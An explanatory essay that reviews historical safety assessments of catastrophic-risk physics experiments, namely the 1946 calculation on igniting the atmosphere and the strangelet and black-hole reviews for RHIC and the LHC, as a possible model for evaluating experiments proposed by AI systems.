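# Safety reviews of high-energy physics experiments as a model for assessing AI-proposed research

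## The physics reviews and what counts as AI-proposed research

High-energy physics is the study of matter and forces through collisions between particles moving at close to the speed of light. Most safety work in the field deals with ordinary hazards such as radiation, high voltage and very cold liquids. On a few occasions, though, physicists have had to ask whether an experiment could start a runaway process that would destroy the Earth. Physicists first asked this in 1942, during the design of the atomic bomb. They asked it again about two colliders, machines that drive two beams of particles into each other head-on. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began work at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started in 2008 at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

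Each time, a small group of physicists wrote down why they thought the answer was no. Their papers give a rough procedure for clearing an experiment whose worst case is human extinction. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have now begun to propose experiments too, so the procedure may have a wider use, but somebody will have to judge whether it works for those experiments.

The bomb designers feared that fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the Sun, might spread through the nitrogen in the air. The fears about colliders all involve things that nobody has observed. A collider could make microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions of the right sort, and some people worried that one would swallow the planet. A strangelet is a small lump of matter with many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with negative charge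 might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter. Vacuum decay would change empty space into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light. Magnetic monopoles, particles with a single north or south pole, might make protons decay.

| Review | Feared event | Who raised it | Who answered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–46 | Runaway fusion in the air or the oceans | Edward Teller, among colleagues at Berkeley in 1942 | Hans Bethe during the war; Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller in a 1946 report | Hot air always loses energy faster than fusion supplies it |
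| RHIC, 1999 | Black holes, vacuum decay, strangelets | Readers' letters and Frank Wilczek's reply in *Scientific American*, July 1999 | Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek | No credible route to catastrophe, no reason to delay |
| LHC, 2003 | The same three, and magnetic monopoles | CERN's management, ahead of the questions it expected | The LHC Safety Study Group, six physicists | No basis for any conceivable threat |
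| LHC, 2008 | The same four, with most of the new work on stable black holes | Outside critics and plaintiffs | The LHC Safety Assessment Group, five physicists; CERN's Scientific Policy Committee checked their work | The 2003 verdict stands, on stronger grounds |

### How each concern came up

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the first alarm to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley. Teller suggested that a fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, might heat the air so fast that nitrogen nuclei would begin to fuse. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train east to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. (Wiescher and Langanke date the trip to the summer of 1942; Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives July 1943, which fits the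 Berkeley meeting less well.) Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and told an interviewer in 1982, "I didn't believe it from the first minute."

The first atomic bomb was tested in July 1945. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the case for safety the following year. Their report now looks like the first review of its kind, but it came too late to inform the test, and outsiders could not check it because it stayed secret until the 1970s.

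*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a lesser-known later review, by a committee of seven that met at Berkeley for a day and a half in January 1978. The committee considered whether the Bevalac, an accelerator for heavy nuclei, might squeeze nuclei hard enough to create a super-dense form of matter that would grow by absorbing everything around it. The members agreed unanimously that this would not happen. The surviving record is one page long, and when Kapusta asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff could not find one. One of the seven was Tsung-Dao Lee, whose speculation with Gian-Carlo Wick had prompted the concern. Teller had also helped to answer a question he had raised himself, and the same thing would happen again at RHIC.

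Public worry about RHIC began with an article about the machine in the March 1999 issue of *Scientific American*. Wong writes in *The Safety of Strangelets* that worried readers then "inundated" the editors with mail. Kapusta quotes two of the letters. One reader feared that physicists might "alter the underlying nature of things". The other, Walter Wagner, had calculated that RHIC was too weak to make a black hole but wanted to know whether that was certain. Wilczek, a theorist then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, replied in the July issue that black holes were not credible. He called strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", but wrote that a doomsday was not plausible there either. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, notes the irony that a physicist trying to calm one scare seems to have started the strangelet scare. By 18 July, *The Sunday Times*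 of London had run the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, convened four physicists that same month, including Wilczek. They finished by the end of September, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven National Laboratory informed the public on 6 October, two days after celebrating the machine's commissioning, in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999).

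The first version of the verdict, quoted in Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000), was that "existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both" ruled out disaster. In the revised version, *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues rely on "well-established physical laws" and no longer treat the evidence from nature as central, which was a real retreat from half of the original argument. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had meanwhile used evidence from stars to reach the same verdict separately, declaring RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt" in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999).

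CERN's managers asked for a safety report in advance, without waiting for a letter. Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) replied with a 14-page report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*. Over the next five years theorists wrote a good deal about microscopic black holes at the LHC, and people outside the laboratory took notice. Physics World reported that Wagner and Luis Sancho had filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop the machine from starting. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* answers two more critics: Rössler, a former chaos theorist who doubted that black holes evaporate, and Plaga, who proposed a scenario in which metastable black holes, ones that last a long time without being fully stable, might be dangerous. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) updated the 2003 work for CERN in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*.

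### Energy, density, cosmic rays and cross sections

Physicists measure collision energy in electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a gap of one volt. The LHC's designers planned for 7 trillion eV (7 TeV) per proton. Two gold nuclei colliding in RHIC have a combined energy of about 40 TeV, more than any earlier accelerator could produce. That is only about six millionths of a joule, whereas a fast pitch in baseball carries more than 100 joules. Jaffe and colleagues used the baseball to correct what they saw as a misunderstanding, that total energy is the danger. If it were, hitting a fastball would be far riskier than any collider experiment. But energy density, the amount of energy in a given volume, could matter, and RHIC squeezes its few microjoules into a space about the size of an atomic nucleus.

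Even there, RHIC was only partly new, because other colliders had already collided single quarks and electrons at higher energies. RHIC differed in colliding hundreds of quarks at once over a comparatively large volume. Strangelets need many quarks in one place, so they are a concern only for machines that collide heavy nuclei, whereas black holes and vacuum decay are concerns whenever a machine reaches a new energy.

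Cosmic rays are particles that reach the Earth from space, a few of them with energies around 10²⁰ eV. A reviewer can use them to argue that collisions like those in a collider already happen in nature. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so a cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ eV to match a collision between two 7 TeV protons. Ellis and colleagues count the cosmic rays above that energy and find that the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The comparison is imperfect because new particles from a cosmic-ray collision move at high speed and may leave the planet, while some of those from a collider may be slow enough to stay. The LHC's reviewers later had to do a great deal of work to address this difference.

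A cross section measures how likely two particles are to react when they meet. Physicists express it as an area, in barns (10⁻²⁸ square metres). Reviewers who don't know the cross section of the feared reaction have to assume a value, and their result can depend entirely on it. In 1946 nobody had measured the cross section for two nitrogen nuclei, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated it from the geometrical size of the nucleus. Wiescher and Langanke report that accelerator measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s gave smaller values, which means the 1946 estimate was conservative.

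### Risk bounds and risk estimates

A risk bound is an upper limit on the probability of an event; the true probability may be far lower, or zero. A risk estimate is a judgement of what the probability actually is. Suppose the equivalent of some experiment has happened naturally a million times, on astronomical bodies that still exist. The chance of disaster per run can then hardly be much above one in a million, but nobody can tell from the count whether it is one in ten million or zero. If the equivalent had happened only a thousand times, the bound would be a thousand times higher, but the experiment would be no more dangerous.

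Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that the figures from RHIC's reviewers were bounds of this sort, consistent with a true risk of zero. Kapusta makes the same point by comparison with a lottery. The American judge Richard Posner, who criticised the RHIC review in a 2004 book, cited a figure of less than 1 in 5 million a year for the destruction of the Earth by strangelets. In a lottery with 5 million tickets, somebody eventually wins, but RHIC could run for ever without causing the disaster, because the laws of physics may not allow it.

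The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have refused to go ahead with the bomb tests if the odds of catastrophe had been worse than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced this estimate, and Bethe, whom Kent consulted through an intermediary, thought Compton had made it up.

Upper bounds on risk can do harm even though they overstate it. Kent argues that anyone who has only a bound should ask whether they would still proceed if the true risk equaled that bound.

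### AI-designed experiments

An experiment is AI-designed if an AI system mainly chose its question, design or settings, regardless of who or what carries it out. AI-proposed research consists of such experiments.

Two cases from 2025, neither of them alarming, show the range of what counts as AI-proposed research. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published layouts for instruments that detect tiny distortions of space. People set the goal, and a search program called Urania found the layouts, some of which are predicted to outperform the best human designs for the next generation of detectors. The non-profit laboratory FutureHouse described Robin, a group of language-model agents that looked for treatments for a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed the hypotheses and experiments and analysed the results,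 while people did the lab work.

The definition depends on who made the choices. A program that picks the beam settings for an accelerator run has designed an experiment in this sense, even if the run is routine. A robot that carries out a chemist's plan has not designed one, and neither has a chatbot that edits the plan's wording.

The physics reviews were rare and took a lot of human work. The RHIC review took four physicists most of a summer. Five authors wrote the 2008 LHC review, drawing on a long separate paper about stable black holes by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. Five members of the CERN Scientific Policy Committee then went through both documents, and the full committee endorsed the result. An AI system can propose experiments continually and at very little expense, in biology or chemistry as readily as in physics, so nobody can spend a summer reviewing each one.

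Whether an experiment gets a safety review can depend on public attention. RHIC's strangelet review followed a letter to a magazine. Jaffe and colleagues remark that somebody could have raised the same question before earlier heavy-ion experiments at Brookhaven and CERN. They thought a dangerous event, though still immeasurably unlikely, was more probable at those experiments' lower energies than at RHIC. But the earlier, less famous experiments attracted no such letter and ran without a strangelet review. A stream of obscure AI proposals cannot rely on public attention to prompt reviews either.

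### The steps of a review

What the physicists did and what critics such as Kent thought they should have done can together be divided into six steps, although none of the physicists worked from a checklist. The reviewers put most of their effort into the first three steps.

1. **Find the mechanism.** Somebody has to name a process by which the experiment could do harm, as Teller did with burning nitrogen. Ellis and colleagues took up the scenarios they found in the scientific literature, which leaves open what nobody has yet thought of.
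2. **Bound it by theory.** The reviewers ask whether known physics lets the process start and keep going. In 1946 that meant comparing energy gained with energy lost; for strangelets it meant listing the conditions that would all have to hold.
3. **Check it against nature.** If cosmic rays have done the same thing for billions of years, the survival of the Moon and the stars limits how dangerous it can be.
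4. **Allow for error.** The safety argument may itself be wrong. Advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's theoretical reasons for dismissing black holes, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* records.
5. **Compare with an acceptable level.** A bound is of little use until somebody says how low is low enough. Jaffe and colleagues expressly declined to, and Kent could find no serious earlier attempt at the question.
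6. **Decide.** A person or body with the power to stop the experiment has to take the answer and act on it. At RHIC the director who convened the panel also ran the laboratory that had built the machine. The LHC reviews went to CERN's Council, where, as CERN (2008) pointed out on the eve of the first beam, the governments of its member states have their seats.

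## Testing for a runaway reaction: the 1946 calculation on igniting the air

The 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller is the simplest of the reviews to follow because it mainly compares how fast very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If the loss is larger at every temperature, no bomb can ignite the air.

Their report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. Popular accounts sometimes get the order wrong. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), for example, dates the findings to about six months before the test. Writers also disagree about when the report was declassified. Nautilus gives 1973, and Wiescher and Langanke give 1979. Both years may be right, because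 the released copy is stamped "verified unclassified", which sounds like a second check on an already declassified document.

### What the physicists knew before the test

The Trinity test went ahead on the basis of wartime calculations that outsiders have mostly never seen. Oppenheimer had called the Berkeley meeting of July 1942 to find out whether an atomic bomb was feasible. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023), tradition has it that the group settled this quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. The worry about igniting the air grew out of the hydrogen bomb discussion. The physicists hoped that the heat of a fission bomb would ignite a tank of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, and Teller asked why it would not also ignite nitrogen.

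Bethe did the first check. In a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled working out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and finding it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and Bethe thought Konopinski's calculations were much better than his own. According to Bethe, Compton saw neither set of calculations, which would explain why he remained afraid. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, may have shared the fear. He was so stunned by the length of the flash at Trinity that he thought for an instant the atmosphere had ignited.

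Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the question in 1943, but it has never been made public, so nobody can say how closely the wartime argument matched the later one. Teller thought the wartime argument was weaker. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the older risk look large. Many years later, in a Web of Stories interview, he described the wartime assurance as "one in a million". No calculation accompanies that figure or the three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton.

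### The ignition condition

A nuclear fire, like an ordinary one, spreads when each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Fusion releases fast particles, which collide with others nearby and keep the air hot. Electrons in the hot air emit X-rays, which carry energy away permanently because air is so transparent to them.

The three authors called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. When it is above 1, the reaction dies out. They calculated it for a range of temperatures, which physicists state in millions of electronvolts (MeV). One MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke trace the method to George Gamow and Teller's 1938 calculation of how fast nuclei fuse inside stars.

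### Energy gained from fusion

Nitrogen was the main concern because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei are easier to rearrange than those of oxygen, which are more tightly bound. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they usually break up at once into different pieces. The most energetic of the likely outcomes is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which share 17.7 MeV. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every reaction released this much, although other likely outcomes release less. For example, the reaction that Bethe remembered as the feared one produces carbon and oxygen and releases only about 10 MeV. Complete fusion into a single silicon nucleus would release more than 17.7 MeV, but it is rare, and the energy leaves as a gamma ray that does not heat the air.

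It was harder to determine how often nitrogen nuclei react when they meet. In place of a measured cross section, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, which amounts to assuming that they react whenever they touch.

Nuclei have positive charge, however, and repel each other. Two nitrogen nuclei need about 8.5 MeV of energy between them to touch. With less than this, they can still occasionally get through the barrier by quantum tunnelling, but the probability falls steeply as the energy drops. The 1946 paper therefore includes two versions of the calculation. The more pessimistic version ignores the repulsion and keeps the cross section at 2 barns for all energies. The other uses 2 barns above the barrier and multiplies this by the tunnelling probability below it. The choice makes a very large difference in cooler air, because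 at a temperature of 1 MeV only about one collision in 500 has enough energy to clear the barrier.

They looked for other reactions that might add to the total. A bomb over the sea could raise clouds of steam, whose hydrogen nuclei might react with nitrogen. The geometric cross section for that pair is only about 1 barn, and most of the possible reactions release too little energy to matter. The neutrons and alpha particles from a first reaction could cause a second, but experimenters had already measured nitrogen's cross section for reacting with these particles, and even at its peaks it was about an eighth of a barn.

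### Energy lost as X-rays

An electron that swerves as it passes a nucleus gives off an X-ray. This process, called bremsstrahlung, is the main way hot air loses energy. The loss depends on the temperature of the electrons, which can differ from that of the nuclei. A fast nucleus transfers energy quickly to other nuclei because they have similar masses, but slowly to the much lighter electrons. The electrons therefore settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it.

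When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons reach only about 0.4 MeV. Cooler electrons radiate less energy, so a reviewer who assumed the same temperature for both would have overestimated the energy lost to radiation and made the air look much safer than it is.

### One point on the curve, by hand

The comparison is closest near 10 MeV, so that is the most useful temperature to check. Two nitrogen nuclei in air that hot approach each other at an average of 1.87 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, about 6% of the speed of light. Ordinary air holds about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, and 2 barns is 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. The number of reactions per second for each nucleus is then

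½ × (4 × 10¹⁹) × (2 × 10⁻²⁴) × (1.87 × 10⁹) ≈ 75,000

where the half avoids counting each pair twice. At 17.7 MeV per reaction, each nucleus gains about 1.3 million MeV per second, or 1.3 MeV per microsecond. The report has a general formula for the harsher assumption, 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond with the temperature T in MeV, and it gives the same answer.

For the loss, a modern textbook formula for slow electrons gives 0.9 MeV per microsecond for the seven electrons that belong to each nucleus, at an electron temperature of 0.4 MeV. Many of these electrons are moving close to the speed of light, which raises the loss by a factor of about 2.3, to 2.1 MeV per microsecond. The safety factor is

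2.1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.6

This agrees with the lowest value Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found, "about 1.6", which occurs just above 10 MeV. The factor in cooler air is in the hundreds or thousands when tunnelling is included.

The factor of 1.6 means that the air could burn at that temperature if fusion supplied 60% more energy than the authors assumed. That margin looks small when the risk is the end of the world. The real margin was wider because they had chosen assumptions that strongly favoured ignition, but they could not tell how much wider without measurements.

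### How much air, and how large a bomb

Reaching 10 MeV is a separate obstacle. Heating a small pocket of air would not work, because the alpha particles would escape before sharing their energy. In the 1946 calculation, an alpha particle needs 57 metres to share its energy in air that hot, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius.

Such a sphere contains about 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV and its seven electrons together add about 6 MeV, for a total of some 6.6 × 10³² MeV. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 4.5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the sphere would take about 1.5 million kilograms, the figure given in the report. The Trinity bomb fissioned little more than one kilogram. The calculation also assumes that all the energy goes into heating the sphere. "Ignition of the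 Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1% would, which raises the requirement at least a hundredfold.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers a reaction that makes carbon and oxygen. These products carry more charge than alpha particles and share their energy within about 7 metres. A sphere of that radius has less than a five-hundredth of the volume needed in the alpha-particle case, so the energy required falls to the equivalent of about 3 tonnes of fissile material. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba released roughly that much in 1961, but a real bomb puts little of its energy into the air in the required form. Wiescher and Langanke note that actual explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees. Bomb size was still the weaker of the two barriers to ignition, since bombs grew a thousandfold or more within a few years. The other barrier,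 that the air loses energy faster than the reaction releases it, does not depend on the bomb. It is also stronger in the carbon and oxygen case, where the smaller release of energy raises the minimum safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7.

A larger region of hot air also loses energy in another way. X-rays on their way out collide with hot electrons and on average take energy from them, a process known as inverse Compton scattering. The bigger the burning region, the more of these collisions happen before the X-rays escape, and the faster the air cools. The 1946 report estimated that this would quench the reaction after it had spread a small distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. According to the report's abstract, Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres. This contradicts Wiescher and Langanke, who take the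 abstract's preceding sentence, about larger future bombs, to mean that such bombs might still be a danger.

### Exaggerating the danger on purpose

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller lacked several facts they needed and had no quick way to get them, so they kept "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". If the air does not ignite under assumptions worse than reality, it will not ignite in reality either, and the reviewer does not need to know the true values.

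| Uncertain quantity | Assumption in the report | Why it overstates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| How often nitrogen nuclei react | 2 barns, the full geometric size | Not every contact leads to a reaction |
| Energy from each reaction | 17.7 MeV every time | Other common outcomes release less |
| Where the energy goes | The products heat the air right where they form | Some of them escape from the hot region |
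| How well a bomb heats the air | No allowance for several possible losses | Less energy would be available to start a reaction |

The method gives a true bound. It also saves work, because reviewers can agree on one sufficiently pessimistic value without debating the others. But it depends on knowing which values are pessimistic enough, and nuclear physics in the 1940s provides a good example of how that judgment can be wrong.

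In 1943 a team at Purdue University measured how readily deuterium fuses with tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen. Chadwick and colleagues quote a team member as saying that for a time Bethe "simply did not believe our results." Measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 then showed that, at the energies that mattered for a bomb, the cross section for this reaction was a hundred times larger than for two deuterium nuclei. The cause was a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei combine unusually easily, which nobody could have predicted from theory. The cross section peaks at 5 barns, several times the geometric size of the two nuclei.

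So the geometric size of the nuclei is not always an upper limit on the reaction cross section. Slow, light nuclei behave like waves much wider than the nuclei themselves, and they can react without touching in the ordinary sense. The assumption holds for nitrogen, because a pair of nitrogen nuclei with enough energy to clear the barrier has a wavelength far smaller than either nucleus, so a single resonance can add very little. A reviewer has to know this difference, because someone who chose the geometric value because it sounded generous would have been badly wrong about tritium.

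The authors concluded that it would be unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But they conceded that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself, and they asked for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

The 1946 paper warns near its end that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might produce a shock and enough radioactive contamination to cause a worldwide catastrophe. This warning deserves more attention than it gets, because the calculation tests only whether a reaction runs away. A safety factor above 1 does not limit how much harm a reaction could do before it dies out.

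### Bridgman's objection and the Oak Ridge measurements

The question came up again before the report was finished. In the summer of 1946 the United States planned to explode atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, one of them under water. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who specialised in high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to the kind of reasoning being offered, arguing that no human mind has enough imagination "to envisage what might happen when we push far into new territory". He added that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to anybody outside the field.

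Bridgman feared that the public would one day learn how flimsy the safety argument had been and turn against science altogether. He does not seem to have expected the world to end. Los Alamos forwarded his views to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, on 13 March 1946, and two days later Bethe published a short article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?". There is no sign that anybody changed the tests. Bridgman's letter may have prompted Konopinski, Marvin and Teller to write up their work, but their report again came too late, dated about three weeks after the underwater bomb went off on 25 July.

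Teller later said that the sea had never been the serious worry. He told Web of Stories that water contains some deuterium, but the nuclei are "so few and far between" that the shock of the explosion would scatter the energy before a reaction could start.

The experimental data came in the early 1950s, after President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. The fullest account comes from Y-12, the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Alexander Zucker, a physicist who arrived there in August 1950, first built a source of nitrogen ions, nitrogen atoms with three electrons removed. From the spring of 1951, he spent about nine months turning one of the plant's old uranium-separating magnets into a 63-inch cyclotron, which accelerates particles as they circle in a magnetic field. Zucker and Harry Reynolds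 then fired nitrogen at nitrogen and found the cross section too small for ignition to be a credible threat.

It is unclear how much the experimenters knew about the reason for the work. In the plant's account, Zucker's task was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air. Wiescher and Langanke report Zucker's recollection that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data were of interest. Reynolds, Scott and Zucker published some of the results soon afterwards in *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 1953).

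This was the right kind of evidence because it replaced the most important assumption. Physicists now put the largest fusion cross section for two nitrogen nuclei at around 1 barn, half the 1946 value. That change alone would double the minimum safety factor to a little over 3. This evidence was also better timed than the 1946 report. According to the plant's timetable, the cyclotron was ready around the start of 1952, before the first full-scale hydrogen device, Mike, exploded that November.

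### Dudley, Bethe and the conditions for burning an ocean

The scare returned in November 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dudley retold Buck's story about Compton's odds and wanted the calculations rerun on a modern computer. Bethe replied in the same journal that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and, according to Nautilus, added, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

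Bethe was right that the 1946 argument contains no odds. It yields a ratio of energies, and a safety factor of 1.6 cannot be converted into a probability. But his certainty had a different basis from the report's. By 1976 he had the Oak Ridge data and decades of much larger explosions to support it. David Hawkins had weaker grounds in 1947, when he wrote in the official history of Los Alamos that "science and common sense" ruled out ignition, only a year after the report's authors had asked for more work. Dudley's request was still reasonable, because a fresh calculation would take little effort and the people building the bombs had done the old one.

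Dudley seems to have got his wish. Two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, studied the problem in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves in plane atmospheres* (1979). They treated the air or the sea as a flat layer and examined burning waves in which the matter and the radiation around it have similar temperatures, and waves in which the matter is far hotter, as in the 1946 calculation. This partly answered the old worry about a more complicated form of burning. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans can sustain a spreading nuclear explosion "under any circumstances".

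Weaver and Wood also calculated what it would take for an ocean to burn. About one hydrogen atom in 6,000 in seawater is deuterium. The ocean would need twenty times as much, or one atom in 300, and an explosion of 20 million megatons to ignite it, 400,000 times the energy of the Tsar Bomba. They called that amount of energy "fantastic". The asteroid that struck Mexico at the end of the age of the dinosaurs released several times more, but seawater contains too little deuterium to burn even with that much energy.

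Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so this second look was hardly independent of the first. Teller said that the second look and the Oak Ridge measurements had raised his assurance from one in a million to "one in many trillions".

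## Breaking a feared event into necessary steps: strangelets at RHIC

In 1946 the physicists knew what air contains, so they could compare how fast it would gain and lose energy. The RHIC committee could not make a similar comparison for strangelets, because nobody knew whether strangelets exist or how they would behave. Jaffe and colleagues instead identified four conditions that would all have to be true before a strangelet could destroy the Earth. A reviewer who can firmly exclude one of them does not have to settle the others.

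### Strange matter

Protons and neutrons are baryons, particles made of three quarks each. They contain only the two lightest kinds of quark, up and down. The heavier strange quark normally decays into one of these. But in very dense matter, where quarks are no longer confined to separate baryons, up and down quarks can turn into strange quarks. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so compression forces up and down quarks into states of higher energy. Eventually it takes less energy to turn some of them into strange quarks, which have their own low-energy states to fill. The result is called strange matter, and the most likely place to find it is deep inside a neutron star.

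In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might have less energy than ordinary nuclei even without external pressure. If so, ordinary nuclei could in principle release energy by turning into strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues explain why the survival of ordinary nuclei does not refute this. Changing one or a few quarks in a nucleus into strange quarks raises its energy, which would fall only if many quarks changed at once. That is so improbable that nuclei would stay as they are, but an existing strangelet would remove this obstacle.

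### How a strangelet could grow

Suppose a collision made a long-lived, negatively charged strangelet that came to rest in the shielding around the machine. A nearby nucleus would capture it, because nuclei are positively charged. The strangelet would drop into the lowest orbit, react with the nucleus and absorb several of its protons and neutrons, releasing energy. It would then be positively charged and repel other nuclei. But if strange matter is most stable with a negative charge, the strangelet would capture electrons until it was negative again, and then it could absorb another nucleus.

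A very large nucleus tends to split because its protons repel each other. Strange matter has almost no net charge, so this repulsion would not limit a strangelet's size. A bigger strangelet would also capture electrons faster, so it would grow exponentially, at least until the heat vaporised the surrounding material and drove it away. Jaffe and colleagues knew of "no absolute barrier" to this process, but they saw ways it could stop early. The strangelet might reach a stable size with positive charge, there might be no stable size it could reach by absorbing the next nucleus, or the released energy might break it up. They did not rely on any of these possibilities because they could not calculate the probabilities.

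A strangelet that stayed positively charged would attract electrons and become the nucleus of an exotic atom. Wagner, one of the *Scientific American* letter-writers, had suggested that it would still fuse with light elements and grow. The committee calculated that a strangelet as heavy as two gold nuclei, with a charge of six, would fuse with hydrogen about once every 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ seconds.

### The four conditions

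A collider could start this process only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest, its stable form has negative charge, and a collision can make such a lump.

Physicists could not determine from theory whether strange matter is stable in bulk, because quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and the gluons that carry forces between them, is too hard to solve at the relevant density. They therefore use a simplified model in which quarks move freely inside a bag, and each unit of the bag's volume adds a fixed amount of energy, called the bag constant. In this model, strange matter is stable only if the bag constant is below the usual values. The committee called stability unlikely but not impossible.

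Searches of ordinary materials had also found no strangelets. A stable strangelet of about 100 baryons might have a charge of seven, so it would behave chemically like nitrogen but be about seven times as heavy. Nobody has found such atoms, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Armstrong, Barish and colleagues note in *Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions* that geological processes might have carried strangelets out of reach.

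Even if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps may not be. A lump's surface adds to its energy, and small lumps have more surface for their size. Ellis and colleagues put the added energy at about 50 MeV per baryon for a strangelet of 20 baryons and 85 MeV per baryon for one of ten. An ordinary nucleus binds each of its baryons with only about 8 MeV. The RHIC committee thought strangelets with fewer than 10 to 30 baryons unlikely to be stable, and those with six or fewer almost certainly unstable. A dangerous strangelet would have to last at least 10⁻⁷ seconds to slow down and stop, but the committee expected small lumps that decay by shedding baryons to disappear within 10⁻⁸ seconds. Armstrong and colleagues, however, cite a 1979 prediction of half-lives up to 10⁻⁴ seconds for strangelets of ten baryons or fewer.

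The charge of strange matter depends on its share of strange quarks. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks have no net charge, but strange quarks are heavier, so strange matter should contain somewhat fewer of them and be positively charged. Gluon forces mostly push quarks apart, but they push strange quarks less, so strengthening them increases the share of strange quarks and can make the matter negative. Stronger gluon forces also make the matter less likely to hold together. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that negative strange matter would need an unreasonably low bag constant to stay bound, and they called it extremely unlikely.

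Other specialists disagreed. In *Detectability of Strange Matter in Heavy Ion Experiments*, Schaffner-Bielich, Greiner and colleagues calculated the masses of strangelets of up to 40 baryons and found that those most likely to survive had a high negative charge, "contrary to previous findings". A companion study, *Properties of Exotic Matter for Heavy Ion Searches*, identified long-lived negative candidates with 10 to 16 baryons. The RHIC review cites neither paper, which is a real gap because they contradict it on two of its four conditions. Ellis and colleagues, who reviewed the safety of the LHC, were more careful and conceded that there is "no rigorous proof" that a stable strangelet must be positive.

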